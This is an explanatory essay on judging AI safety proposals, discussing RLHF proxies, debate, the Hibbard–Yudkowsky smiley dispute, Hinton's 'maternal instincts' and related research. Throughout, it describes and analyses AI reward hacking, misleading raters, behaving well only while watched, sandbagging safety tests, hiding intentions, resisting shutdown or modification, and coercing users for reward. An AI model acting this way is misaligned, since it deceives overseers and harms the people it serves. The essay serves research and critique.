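# How to tell a real AI safety proposal from a restated goal

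## What a safety proposal has to contain

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Developers of today's language models pursue it mostly through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect human judgments of a model's answers, fit a scoring model to those judgments, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers have proposed many supplements and replacements, in part because human judgment may fail when a system's work is too difficult for people to check.

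Some of these proposals describe how a safe system would come about, while others restate the wish for a safe system in technical language. The two are easy to confuse because they use the same vocabulary and sometimes appear on the same page. Four terms help to tell them apart.

Every safety proposal starts from a *desideratum*, a property that someone wants a system to have, stated without any account of what would produce it. The *target* specifies what the system should do, for whom, and at what level of capability, for example a research assistant slightly better than its human colleagues that reports experimental results to them accurately. The *mechanism* is the set of parts, training steps or rules that should produce the property, and an explanation of how they produce it. A *proxy* is something measurable that stands in for a property nobody can measure directly, as an exam mark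 stands in for understanding. A reviewer should be able to find the target and the mechanism as well as the desideratum, and to identify each place where a proxy has replaced the property people wanted.

### Three plans for an honest model

Suppose a team submits the plan "the model will be honest". This is a goal, and it gives a developer no instructions for reaching it. The team also has not specified whether the model must be honest about its own reasons as well as about facts, or whether the goal covers questions whose answers no human can check. No experiment could count against the plan, because the team has not committed to a procedure that could be tested. Rewording the plan in technical terms, such as "We will instil a robust truthfulness objective", adds no content.

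Another team proposes to reward answers that human raters believe. A programmer could start on this tomorrow, so the plan has a mechanism. But because the mechanism rewards belief instead of truth, training favours a false answer whenever it convinces more raters than the true one.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) explains how training can drift from its aim by distinguishing three rewards. The first is correctness, which is what people want but takes experts without a time limit to establish. The second is the rating that an ordinary, hurried evaluator gives. The third is the automatic score used in training, which imitates those ratings because asking a person every time costs too much. The training score is therefore a proxy for human ratings, which are themselves a proxy for correctness, so a model can raise its training score without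 becoming more correct. Wen and colleagues also reported experiments in which human approval rose after RLHF while correctness barely changed, but those results are in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code and found no support for the original claims after correcting one of the experiments. The distinction between the three rewards does not depend on those experiments.

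Better evidence comes from a setting with an AI judge in place of human raters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model accepted its solution. They knew the right answers but didn't use them in this training, so they could compare reward with accuracy. Reward kept rising after accuracy peaked and began to fall, because the model was learning what the judge would accept. The result carries over to human raters only by analogy, though the incentive is the same.

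A reviewer should therefore respond differently to the bare goal and the rater plan. The bare goal fails because it has no procedure to run, so asking that team for more rigour about honesty would waste time. The rater plan has a procedure, but it can get worse the longer it runs, so that team needs to give a reason to expect that what raters believe will match what is true.

A plan based on debate offers such a reason. In debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced in 2018, one AI gives an answer, another attacks it, and a judge who has read both decides who wins. Training rewards the winner. Some invented numbers show why this might favour true answers over believable ones. Say that a judge who reads an answer alone accepts a certain true answer 70% of the time and a certain false one 90% of the time. Rewarding acceptance favours the false answer.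 Now let an opponent speak. If the opponent talks the judge out of half of those acceptances when the answer is false, and out of a tenth when it is true, the false answer wins 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the time and the true one 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%. In general, truth pays better when

*t*(1 − *m*) > *f*(1 − *d*),

where *t* and *f* are the acceptance rates of the true and the false answer without an opponent, *d* is the share of acceptances that the opponent overturns when the answer is false, and *m* is the share it overturns when the answer is true. The argument for a high *d* and a low *m* is that a false answer contains a flaw to point at and a true one does not. If *m* rose to 0.4 in the example, the true answer would win only 42% of the time and the advantage would be gone.

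Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, all of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked out such a plan at length. Their target is narrow. They consider a slightly superhuman agent doing research inside an AI company, on technical questions that involve no value judgments, and the harm they want to prevent is sabotage of that research, for instance through false results. Their argument needs four claims:

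- Training has brought the debaters close to the equilibrium of the game, where each plays its best strategy.
- Close to that equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small, stated fraction of cases.
- Continued training during use keeps the error rate under a fixed bound.
- The setting is one in which errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues also state their assumptions. The model must not hold back during training to keep certain strategies from being reinforced. A dishonest debater must not be able to succeed with an argument whose flaw is too hard for either side to find. The human judgments at the bottom of the process must reward correct answers reliably enough. In 2025, they did not think anyone could yet make a strong case for safety on this basis. Their plan is unproven, but critics can identify the claim that looks weakest and experimenters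 can test it.

Kenton and colleagues did something close to that. They also ran a version of the training described above with a critic, which received whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when they rewarded correct answers directly. The gain is small, but accuracy also held up under further training, which matters more because in most real uses nobody has an answer key to show when to stop. The benefit depended on a word limit for the critic. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem because the judge gave weight to length, so *m* in the inequality rose sharply. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but somewhat restricted what the critic could explain.

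Human judges have weaknesses too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetorical devices such as jargon and padding moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes debate as a promising way to train models, with exploitation of the judge still an open problem, which seems a fair reading of the evidence.

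Other mechanisms could meet the same requirement. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) rewards an answer for how much it helps a separate "expert" model predict what other models will answer. If *A* is the answer being scored and *B* is another model's answer, the score is log P(*B* | *A*) − log P(*B*), the improvement in the expert's forecast of *B* once it has seen *A*. Sincere, informative answers should score well because they carry information about the world, and the other answers also depend on the world. The paper proves that when all the models share the same prior beliefs, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, so no model gains by deviating alone, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher score. A second theorem relaxes the unrealistic assumption of shared beliefs, provided the pool of models is large and varied enough. In one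 experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters had lost truthfulness through training on deceptive answers, and an expert with only 135 million parameters supplied the signal to restore most of it. The theorems cover a model that deceives alone, but collusion among several models remains an open problem.

These plans define honesty differently. Qiu and colleagues count a model as honest if it reports its own answer unaltered, even if that answer is mistaken. Kenton and colleagues measure whether the final answer is correct, so a sincere mistake counts as a failure. Getting a model to report what it knows instead of what people would believe is a research problem in its own right, called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The goal "the model will be honest" could mean any of these, so stating it alone doesn't show that there is a choice to make.

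### Byrnes's source-code question

Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, bluntly asks for a mechanism in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). If you want the AI to care about Y, he asks, "what source code should you write?" And what training environments should you use?

The code here is mainly the reward function, which scores an AI's behaviour during training so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. It can reward the wrong thing. In a well-known case, an AI playing a boat-racing game collected points by steering its boat in circles and never finished the course. The environments also matter, because an agent of this type forms its own estimate of what is good from the situations it has met, and that estimate can differ from the reward function in unfamiliar situations. A team that rewarded true answers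 perfectly, but only to mathematics problems, would still have said little about what its model will do when someone asks whether it made a mistake last week.

Byrnes raised this question about "Welcome to the Era of Experience", an essay by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning. "Welcome to the Era of Experience" states a goal, a general-purpose AI that users can reliably steer towards whatever behaviour they choose, and sketches a mechanism for reaching it. A neural network would pick measurable signals that suit the user's request and combine them into a reward. For "improve my fitness", the signals might be heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, and the user's reported satisfaction would correct the mixture over time.

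Silver and Sutton named specific reward signals, which let Byrnes identify specific ways they could fail. An AI could earn reward for steps by strapping the user's tracker to a paint shaker, for sleep by drugging the user, and for satisfaction by forcing the user to report it. In his view, adjusting the mixture of signals does not help if every available mixture rewards something dangerous. The objection assumes an AI able and willing to coerce people, so it applies to the powerful future agents that Silver and Sutton have in mind but hardly to a fitness app. It also rests on a few examples, which do not prove that every mixture is bad, but the exchange does concern a definite design.

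In a podcast interview, Silver imagined a system whose "overall goal is to support human well-being" and which would notice people's distress and change course. Byrnes asked what code would give a system that goal. Silver's mechanism had a restatement of the desired outcome where it needed a reward function. Byrnes admits that he has no good answer either.

### Why restated goals survive in alignment

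In most engineering, a vague plan does not last long because someone builds the thing and it breaks. Reinforcement learning currently works this way. Byrnes describes developers training an agent, watching what it does, switching it off if they dislike the result, changing the reward or the environment, and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time and then fail badly. A system good enough at planning would treat the developers' intervention as an obstacle and plan around it, if necessary by behaving well while they watched. Developers could not safely test what such a system would do with a real opportunity to escape their control, which is what people most want to know about it.

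Indirect tests are still possible, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, note that many researchers doubt whether observing behaviour can ever support the guarantees they need, partly because of possible deception. Buhl and colleagues avoid part of this problem by targeting uses where a few errors do little damage, so developers can let errors happen and correct them through further training. Developers can't do this in high-stakes uses, where years may pass before a failure reveals that a proposal lacks a mechanism.

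The word "alignment" can also make a restated goal look like a proposal. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that alignment is a relation, so anyone who uses the word must say what should be aligned and with what. They distinguish three concepts of alignment in the research literature.

- *Task Reliability* concerns an AI's measurable behaviour on particular tasks, and the standard is what its developers intend. A model that follows instructions more accurately is better aligned.
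- *Social Judiciousness* concerns AI systems as society uses them, and the standard comes from outside the developer. A recommender system that maximises clicks exactly as designed is misaligned if it feeds addiction or polarisation.
- *Takeover Avoidance* concerns what highly capable future systems optimise for. The fear is that such a system would pursue ends hostile to people and conceal them until nobody could interfere.

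Jha and colleagues argue that an intervention can serve one of these concepts and harm another. Their main example is work to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. Fewer hallucinations mean less misinformation, which serves Social Judiciousness. But the same work makes models more competent and may help them better understand their own situation. Someone worried about takeover could object that a misaligned model would use that competence to deceive its overseers or to underperform on purpose in safety tests. Similarly, developers who train a model to keep its written reasoning free of anything objectionable get the output they wanted, but may also teach the model to hide its intentions.

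Nobody knows how large the conflict is. Jha and colleagues list how often reducing hallucinations strengthens the abilities that scheming would require as a question for future research. They also grant that some measures, such as filtering training data, can serve several concepts at once. Their examples show that a conflict is possible, which is reason enough for a reviewer to insist that a proposer say which concept the proposal addresses. An "honest" model might be one that gives the answers its developers want, one that does not spread falsehoods through a population, or one that does not conceal its aims from the people overseeing it. The mathematics results of Kenton and colleagues are direct evidence about correct answers to checkable questions, but applying them to concealed aims takes a good deal of further argument.

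Once the target is settled, a reviewer can replace the safety word (the term, such as "honest", used to promise safety) with its definition, fix one reading and ask what it rules out. The reviewer can next trace the steps from design to safe behaviour, and then look for a case in which everyone follows the proposal and the system is still unsafe. Writing the requirements as mathematics and building the mechanism come afterwards because they take the most work. Proposals that leave the mechanism for a future AI to find need separate treatment because people have trouble checking alignment research.

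## Replacing the safety word with its definition

The first test takes a few minutes. The reviewer underlines every use of the safety word and its variants ("trustworthy", "trust", "trustworthiness") in the proposal. The reviewer then replaces each one with what somebody would observe if the system had the property, rereads the text, and marks any instructions that a developer could still follow.

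Suppose a team writes, "Our assistant will be trustworthy because we will build trust into its core objectives." One observable meaning of "trustworthy" is that the assistant does what it has said it will do. The sentence then becomes "Our assistant will do what it has said it will do because we will build doing so into its core objectives", which doesn't give a developer a method to implement. Suppose another team writes, "Our assistant will be trustworthy because testers will look for broken promises, and we will lower its reward for each one they find." The same substitution leaves the method in the second half of that sentence unchanged. It also makes a weakness easier to see, since the penalty covers only the broken promises that testers find.

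Some properties are hard to define in observable terms. For example, a model with concealed aims may behave just like one without them until the difference matters. In such cases, the reviewer has to write down the closest observable property and note that it is a proxy. The test is also fair only when applied to the whole proposal, because an author may use "caring" as shorthand on the first page and describe the training on the ninth.

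### Where the test comes from

The best-known example of an answer that only restates the question is in Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673). Examiners ask a would-be doctor why opium makes people sleep. He answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", whose nature is to make the senses drowsy, and they admit him to the profession. If we replace the phrase with its definition, his answer is that opium makes people sleep because it makes people sleep. Philosophers of the period criticized such answers too. Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* recounts that Joseph Glanvill dismissed the claim that fire burns by virtue of its heat as "an empty dry return to the Question". John Locke thought that explaining digestion by a digestive faculty was just saying that something able to digest does the digesting.

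In "What Is Science?", a 1966 talk to science teachers, the physicist Richard Feynman described a schoolbook that showed a wind-up toy dog, asked what made it move, and gave the answer "energy". He advised teachers to have pupils restate what they had learned without using the new word. This shows whether a pupil can describe the spring and gears that move the toy or has only learned the word "energy".

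The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer found two versions of this fault in his own field. In "Surrogates for Theories" (1998), which the blog post *Theories in Psychology* (2013) quotes at length, he complained about one-word explanations, broad nouns that specify no underlying mechanism. In a later Association for Psychological Science article, *Surrogates for Theory*, he separated these from circular restatements, or redescriptions, which repeat the observation in slightly different terms. For example, researchers said that many people split money equally in a bargaining game, contrary to game theory's prediction, because they have an "inequality aversion". A one-word explanation names something other than the observation, but so loosely that it fits any result. Psychologists used "representativeness", roughly the habit of judging by resemblance, to explain both why gamblers expect a run of reds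 to end and why people expect a basketball player's run of successful shots to continue.

Replacing the safety word with its definition exposes a circular restatement at once. A one-word explanation can still pass this test, because the team proposing it can define the word differently for each case, so a reviewer should also try the word on opposite behaviours. If the team would call an AI caring whether it told a frightened patient the truth about a prognosis or withheld it, the word can't yet be used to predict what the AI will do. Gigerenzer (2024), in *Can psychology learn from the natural sciences?*, traces such substitutes for theory to a conflict between wanting a theory and wanting to avoid both the effort of building one and the risk of refutation. People who write safety proposals presumably feel the same conflict.

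Programmers can also mislead themselves through the names they give the parts of their programs. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's describes the mistake as naming a part after what you would like it to do. The AI researcher Drew McDermott attacked this habit in "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976). In a passage reproduced in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he argued that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needs to be shown. He suggested renaming the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You*, an essay by the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, repeats another of McDermott's examples, in which a program stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two labels. If somebody renames the second label "G1073", the program records only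 that happiness is a G1073.

Renaming works well on diagrams and code, where a full definition would not fit. Suppose a proposal's diagram has a box labelled "ethics module", and a reviewer relabels it "component 7". A reader can still work out what the box is for if the text specifies what goes into component 7, how developers train it and what the rest of the system does with its output. Otherwise, the proposal only named the component without describing it.

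Yudkowsky's "Taboo Your Words" applies the substitution to disputes. Two people argue over whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there to hear it, and then agree not to say "sound". One now says that the tree causes vibrations in the air, the other says that nobody has an experience of hearing, and they have nothing left to argue about. His "Applause Lights" tests for sentences that exist to win approval by reversing them. "We need to balance the risks and opportunities of AI" becomes "We shouldn't balance the risks and opportunities of AI". Hardly anyone would defend the reversed sentence, so the audience probably learned nothing new from the original.

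### Hibbard's loving machines

A long argument between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, shows what the test can and cannot catch. In 2001 Hibbard proposed designing intelligent machines so that "their primary, innate emotion is unconditional love for all humans". He replaced the safety word, "love", with his own definition, writing that machines that love us want us to be happy and prosper. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it.

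This proposal passes the first test because a reviewer can delete "love" and still have a procedure that engineers could try. But "happiness" here means whatever a trained recogniser scores as an expression of happiness, so the machine would learn to bring about expressions that score well. The score is a proxy for happiness, and Yudkowsky objected to it in a 2006 draft of a book chapter, asking whether a superintelligence built this way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

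In *Re: Two draft papers*, a message to a public mailing list, Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky had confused Hibbard's idea with a failed neural network from a story about the US Army, attacked a version that Hibbard had since replaced, and assumed a poor implementation. Hibbard wrote that such a powerful machine would recognise human expressions better than people do and would certainly not be fooled by molecular smileys. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that the scenario is contradictory because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a human face.

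In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky answered that the difficulty is deciding which of the two images to count as a smile. Any program can detect that they differ, but the training examples leave open which one counts. In an army story that Yudkowsky admits may be a legend, a network learned to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks, then failed in the Pentagon's own tests. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

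Labelled examples alone don't determine how to classify any other image. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are *N* = 2^65,536 possible images and 2^N ways to divide them into smiles and everything else. Each newly labelled image rules out half of the remaining divisions, so *n* labels leave 2^(N − n). With images of only three pixels, there are 8 images and 256 divisions. Labelling five of the images leaves 8 divisions, which cover every possible combination of labels for the other three. How a learner classifies unlabelled images therefore depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to extend examples in one way and not another.

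This argument shows only that a learner could go wrong. A learner with a suitable bias can still generalise very well from a tiny fraction of the possible cases. Today's language models easily recognise that a molecular smiley is not a happy person, so Hibbard has turned out to be right on the narrow question of what a capable machine could recognise.

Yudkowsky had better arguments, though. *Re: Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006) points out that the AI is its code, so nobody hands it the code to inspect and return if faulty. A machine may work out that its designers meant something else while the old recogniser goes on supplying its rewards. The designers also couldn't correct the recogniser in time. While the machine is weak, it can't make molecular smileys, so nobody labels one "not a smile". By the time it can make them, the reward from a vast number of smileys outweighs the programmers'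 frowns.

Another objection applies even if Hibbard has a perfect recogniser, one that accepts every human smile and nothing else. A weak machine could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would appear to work well, but a powerful one could wire human faces into permanent smiles. The recogniser has made no mistake in this case, so Hibbard's complaint about poor implementation does not answer the objection.

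That complaint also weakened his proposal, because the 2001 text gave a procedure but the defence relied on a good implementation that Hibbard had not described. Yudkowsky retorted that by this standard "all you need for Friendly AI is a computer program", with the choice of program left as an implementation issue. In *Magical Categories* he described the general fault as relying on "simple little words that turn out to carry all the desired functionality". Hibbard had some excuse, since many researchers discuss reinforcement learning without fixing an algorithm, and an early proposal can leave details for later. But his proposal's safety depended on the missing detail, which made that detail an unfilled step, a place where a word stands in for a process nobody has described.

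Hibbard had changed the design in 2004, replacing the fixed recogniser with two sets of learning processes. One would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, reinforced by the agreement of the humans it currently recognised. The other would learn how to behave, with happiness as the reward. This helps with a recogniser that goes out of date but, as Yudkowsky pointed out, not with a machine that manufactures agreement. The design is also circular, because the system's current idea of a human determines whose agreement counts.

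In 2008 Hibbard changed the target to people's long-term life satisfaction, and four years later he published a correction, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012). He proposed a new design in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). The book credits Yudkowsky as a leader in warning about such dangers, and its title page lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, as one of Hibbard's affiliations. Machines would now learn human values statistically, and a mathematical rule would score outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at a different time. If a machine drugged everyone into contentment next year, for example, the values people hold today could still count against it. The rule directly addresses the problem of permanent smiles. Hibbard acknowledged that the design was "collectivist and intrusive" and went against his own somewhat libertarian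 instincts. He makes accurately learned values the key to avoiding harmful actions, so "accurately" is now the word to underline, and it brings back the old problem of extending examples to new cases.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, offered much less detail. He told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that developers should give AI "maternal instincts". Hinton expects any smart AI agent to quickly acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He therefore thinks people should stop trying to dominate AI. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He added that most superintelligent AI mothers would not want to get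 rid of the instinct "because they don't want us to die".

In observable terms, a system with a maternal instinct would protect people and attend to their needs, even when doing so harmed it, and would keep doing so as it became more capable. Substituting this into Hinton's advice gives "Developers should build AI that protects people and attends to their needs, even when doing so harms it, and keeps doing so as it becomes more capable." This sentence doesn't specify a reward function or training step, so it doesn't answer Byrnes's question about source code.

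Hinton's remark about not wanting to lose the instinct does contain an argument. A system judges a proposed change to itself by its current goals. If it wants people to live and foresees that it would let them die without the instinct, it has a reason to refuse the change. This explains how care might last, but it assumes the system already cares. Hinton himself does not seem certain of it. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), drawing on the news agency EFE, reports that in October 2026 he questioned whether the drive could last in systems that can change their own code.

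The proposal may be as empty as the dormitive virtue, though some philosophers would say that even the dormitive virtue is not quite empty. Taylor notes that Molière's candidate at least points to the opium, and not to the sleepers or their surroundings. An investigator would therefore know to study the drug. Chemists who did so could find alkaloids such as morphine, which resemble peptides that the body makes and bind to opiate receptors in the brain. In Taylor's view, an explanation has to report something that the effect depends on, and it has to suit the context. A metaphysician who takes powers to be basic features of the world might accept the candidate's answer, but people in a clinic usually want to know the mechanism so that they can intervene.

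Hinton's proposal has this kind of content because it places safety in what the system wants, rather than in its supervisors or restraints, and chooses care over submission as the target. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) presents the idea as an alternative to making AI an obedient assistant, and Hinton has drawn the same contrast by saying that "you can't fire your mother". Many sensible people believe the opposite, that AI should obey people instead of mothering them, so Hinton's proposal isn't an applause light. A system that cared for people might also refuse to let them switch it off if it judged that they still needed it, which conflicts with corrigibility, a system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. But a developer who fully agreed with the proposal would still not know what to build.

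Critics have objected to both the target and the missing mechanism, often together. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, calls the metaphor sexist for treating care and self-sacrifice as naturally female, and notes that researchers dispute whether people have a maternal instinct. She also reports two other objections. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagrees about the target, and wants "human-centred AI" that preserves people's dignity and agency. "Human-centred" needs a definition as much as "maternal" does. The philosopher Paul Thagard argues that maternal instincts in humans depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack, so a machine could at best simulate caring, with no guarantee of how it would act once its incentives changed.

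Thagard's objection applies most directly to the mechanism. A mother's care shows that a more capable being can look after a less capable one, but she has a body and computers don't, so developers can't copy the example directly. Something else might still produce similar behaviour. The argument has continued as Hinton has repeated his proposal. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reported a dispute among cognitive scientists after he spoke in New York.

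Hinton has not claimed to know how to build such a system. When asked in November 2025 whether work on the idea had begun, he answered "Not really" and called it one of the great hopes. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, quotes that answer and tries to supply a mechanism in a very small simulated world. Balogh reverses the roles, arguing that a machine must learn care before it can give it. One network, the "mother", trains another, the "child", and then leaves.

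In this world a few people get thirsty, and the child has two time steps to serve each request. It also has a task of its own that earns reward, and the water may be poisoned. Balogh fixes a scale of harm in advance: 0 for poisoning someone, 0.2 for missing a deadline, and 1 when no harm occurs. For each action, the child estimates *C*, the smallest harm it can guarantee not to exceed if it acts that way now and as well as possible afterwards. The action's acceptability is

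*g* = 1 − *C*.

The child may choose only among actions with *g* of at least ½ or, if there are none, among those with the highest *g*. It chooses between the remaining actions according to its own reward. Suppose that someone is waiting, the water is poisoned and two steps are left. Handing over the water scores 0. Doing its own task harms nobody immediately but leaves too little time to replace the water and serve it, so this scores 0.2. Replacing the water scores 1, so it is the only action allowed.

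Balogh uses a veto because rewards can exceed a penalty. If the child loses 10 points for neglecting someone but gains 12 more from its own task than from helping, it scores higher by neglecting them. A fixed penalty works only if the child's own rewards are capped and the penalty is large enough. Balogh also proves that if a learner's objective and inputs take no account of what happens to the other person, it learns the same behaviour whichever outcomes count as harmful. Care therefore has to come from outside the learner's own objective. In the experiments, networks trained under the scheme caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

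This version passes both the substitution and renaming tests. An engineer could still build the system if the mother were called "network A", the child "network B" and care "the filter". But the guarantees require a correct model of the world, a scale of harm supplied by people and a complete list of the relevant situations. The world Balogh models has twenty-seven. Balogh leaves language models to future work, and nobody yet knows whether a large model forms the kind of internal description the method needs. The filter also differs from what Hinton described. It works while the learner cannot alter it, and Balogh has no general result on whether a learner that could remove it would keep it.

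## Fixing one reading and asking what it rules out

After a reviewer has replaced the safety word, the remaining text may still describe more than one system. Suppose a team proposes an AI that "only gives advice" to the operators of a power grid. A critic objects that it would be useless, because operators have only seconds to react to a fault. The team answers that operators could let the AI carry out its own advice in an emergency. Another critic objects that an AI in control of the grid could black out a country, and the team answers that the AI only gives advice. The team has now described two different systems, though each answer sounds reasonable.

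Let *r* be one reading of the proposal, detailed enough that an engineer would know what to build. The team has shown that some reading is useful and that some reading is safe. It needs to show that a single reading is both:

∃*r* [useful(*r*) ∧ safe(*r*)],

where ∃*r* means "there is a reading *r* such that". A garage that sells a fast car and a cheap car may have no car that is both. The reviewer should therefore ask the team to write down one reading, and then put every objection to that reading.

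### Yudkowsky's question and Christiano's reply

Yudkowsky kept asking some junior alignment researchers, "What do you want the system to do?" A listener paraphrased the conversation in a write-up that merged the researchers into one person called Bob. Yudkowsky agreed to its publication but cautioned that it missed a lot and got some things wrong.

Bob assumes that somebody has found the right training objective and proposes a way to make the trained system pursue it. Developers would get a human-level AI that answers questions, then have it build a human-level agent. Yudkowsky interrupts to ask what the system is for. Bob says it shouldn't develop goals of its own, then that it shouldn't kill us and should share our values, and finally that it could work out for itself what to do. Yudkowsky replies that this means giving a superintelligent system complete freedom and hoping it doesn't kill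 us. He compares Bob to a start-up founder who talks excitedly about a database but can't say who the customer is.

In the discussion that followed, a commenter listed faults that Yudkowsky often finds in alignment plans. One is leaving the AI's task vague, which lets planners assume the AI is powerful when someone calls it useless and weak when someone calls it dangerous. Critics of a plan described only at a high level also have to argue against every version of it, which is partly why Yudkowsky's 2018 objections to an approach of Paul Christiano's were so long. Some planners never choose between an AI that does limited tasks and accepts correction and one that acts on humanity's considered values, so they believe they have avoided the problems of both. Others rely on especially dangerous abilities that the task may not require, such as extensive reasoning about human minds. Still others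 propose work that would take too long, which they might notice if they imagined the circumstances in which developers will have to use the AI.

Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, partly agreed. He thinks people should be highly sceptical of any abstract story they can't make concrete, and that some proposals look realistic only because their supporters avoid specifics. But he thinks Yudkowsky reaches this diagnosis far too quickly, drawing on a list of ten to a hundred errors that Yudkowsky attributes to people whenever possible.

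Christiano also answered the question. He wants AI to run factories, write software and manage militaries about as well as unaligned AI would, so that people could compete with a smaller group that used unaligned AI freely. He also wants it to help with alignment research, negotiate and enforce agreements between AI companies, make policy, and respond to new technological risks. He says a good outcome would be "like humans but faster". He describes the technical problem as building competitive AI that doesn't disempower humanity. He thinks researchers should keep that goal in mind day to day, rather than a story about one particular feat, such as an AI building nanotechnology.

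The nanotechnology example comes from Yudkowsky's belief that an aligned AI will have to perform a "pivotal act", a decisive action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Christiano thinks this belief makes a broad answer look evasive to Yudkowsky. He finds it plausible that many kinds of limited system could greatly speed up research, and thinks Yudkowsky's claims about what particular systems can and can't do are poorly supported. He argues that someone in 1800 with a crystal ball showing the year 2000 would fail Yudkowsky's test, because the truth would be too complicated to seem like a concrete picture. Christiano thinks the real dispute is about how hard alignment is, what AI will be able to do and how policy will respond, and that Yudkowsky should argue about whether aligned AI can compete if he doubts it can.

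Another participant objected that equally capable aligned AI would not be enough if attackers have the advantage. Christiano expects defensive technology, laws and treaties to handle such threats for a long time, and he expects stronger international government if they can't.

Christiano is right that a broad target can be definite. "About as well as unaligned AI" commits him to a strong system. If a critic calls that system dangerous, he can't reply that it is only a modest assistant. If aligned AI turns out much worse at these jobs, his plan has failed by its own standard. Bob's plan has no such standard. Yudkowsky's question is also better suited to proposals than to research on techniques. One commenter compared Bob to a cryptographer, who can improve passwords without saying what people will do with their accounts. That defence would work for someone studying how neural networks acquire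 goals, but Bob was proposing to build an agent.

### Popper on what a claim forbids

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general reason for fixing a reading in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), where he measured the content of a scientific claim by what it rules out. "All planets move in circles" rules out every non-circular path. "All planets move in ellipses" rules out less, because a circle is a kind of ellipse. "All planets move somehow" rules out nothing, so no observation of a planet's path could count against it.

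In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper recalled what had bothered him about Alfred Adler's psychology, which explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. If one man pushed a child into the water to drown it and another gave his life trying to save the child, an Adlerian could say that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, predicted how far the sun would bend starlight, and measurements during the 1919 eclipse could have refuted it.

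A definite claim can also lose its content later, if its defenders meet each objection by redefining a word or adding an exception until the claim is compatible with everything. Popper still accepted an added assumption if it made the theory easier to refute, and Imre Lakatos later developed this condition into a way of judging whole series of revisions. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory by assuming an unseen planet. But they also calculated where to look for it, and in 1846 they found Neptune.

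Popper was writing about theories, whereas a safety proposal is partly a design. It can forbid outcomes, such as an error rate above one in a thousand, and it can forbid design choices, such as rewarding a model for its users' approval. Strictness alone doesn't make a proposal safe. A plan to train a model only on cookery books forbids a great deal and gives no reason to expect safety. A reviewer can put Popper's point to a team as a few questions:

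- What will the system do, for whom, and how capable does it have to be?
- Would it still be worth building if it could do nothing more than that?
- What is the worst it could do with the abilities it needs for the job?
- Which design choice, training step or test result would break the proposal's own rules?
- Has the description of the system changed since the last objection? If so, does it still rule out as much, and do the answers to earlier objections still hold?

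### Tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend donating to Yudkowsky's organisation, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of his complaints was that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an *agent*, which acts to maximise some quantity, and overlooked the possibility that it could be a *tool*. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user.

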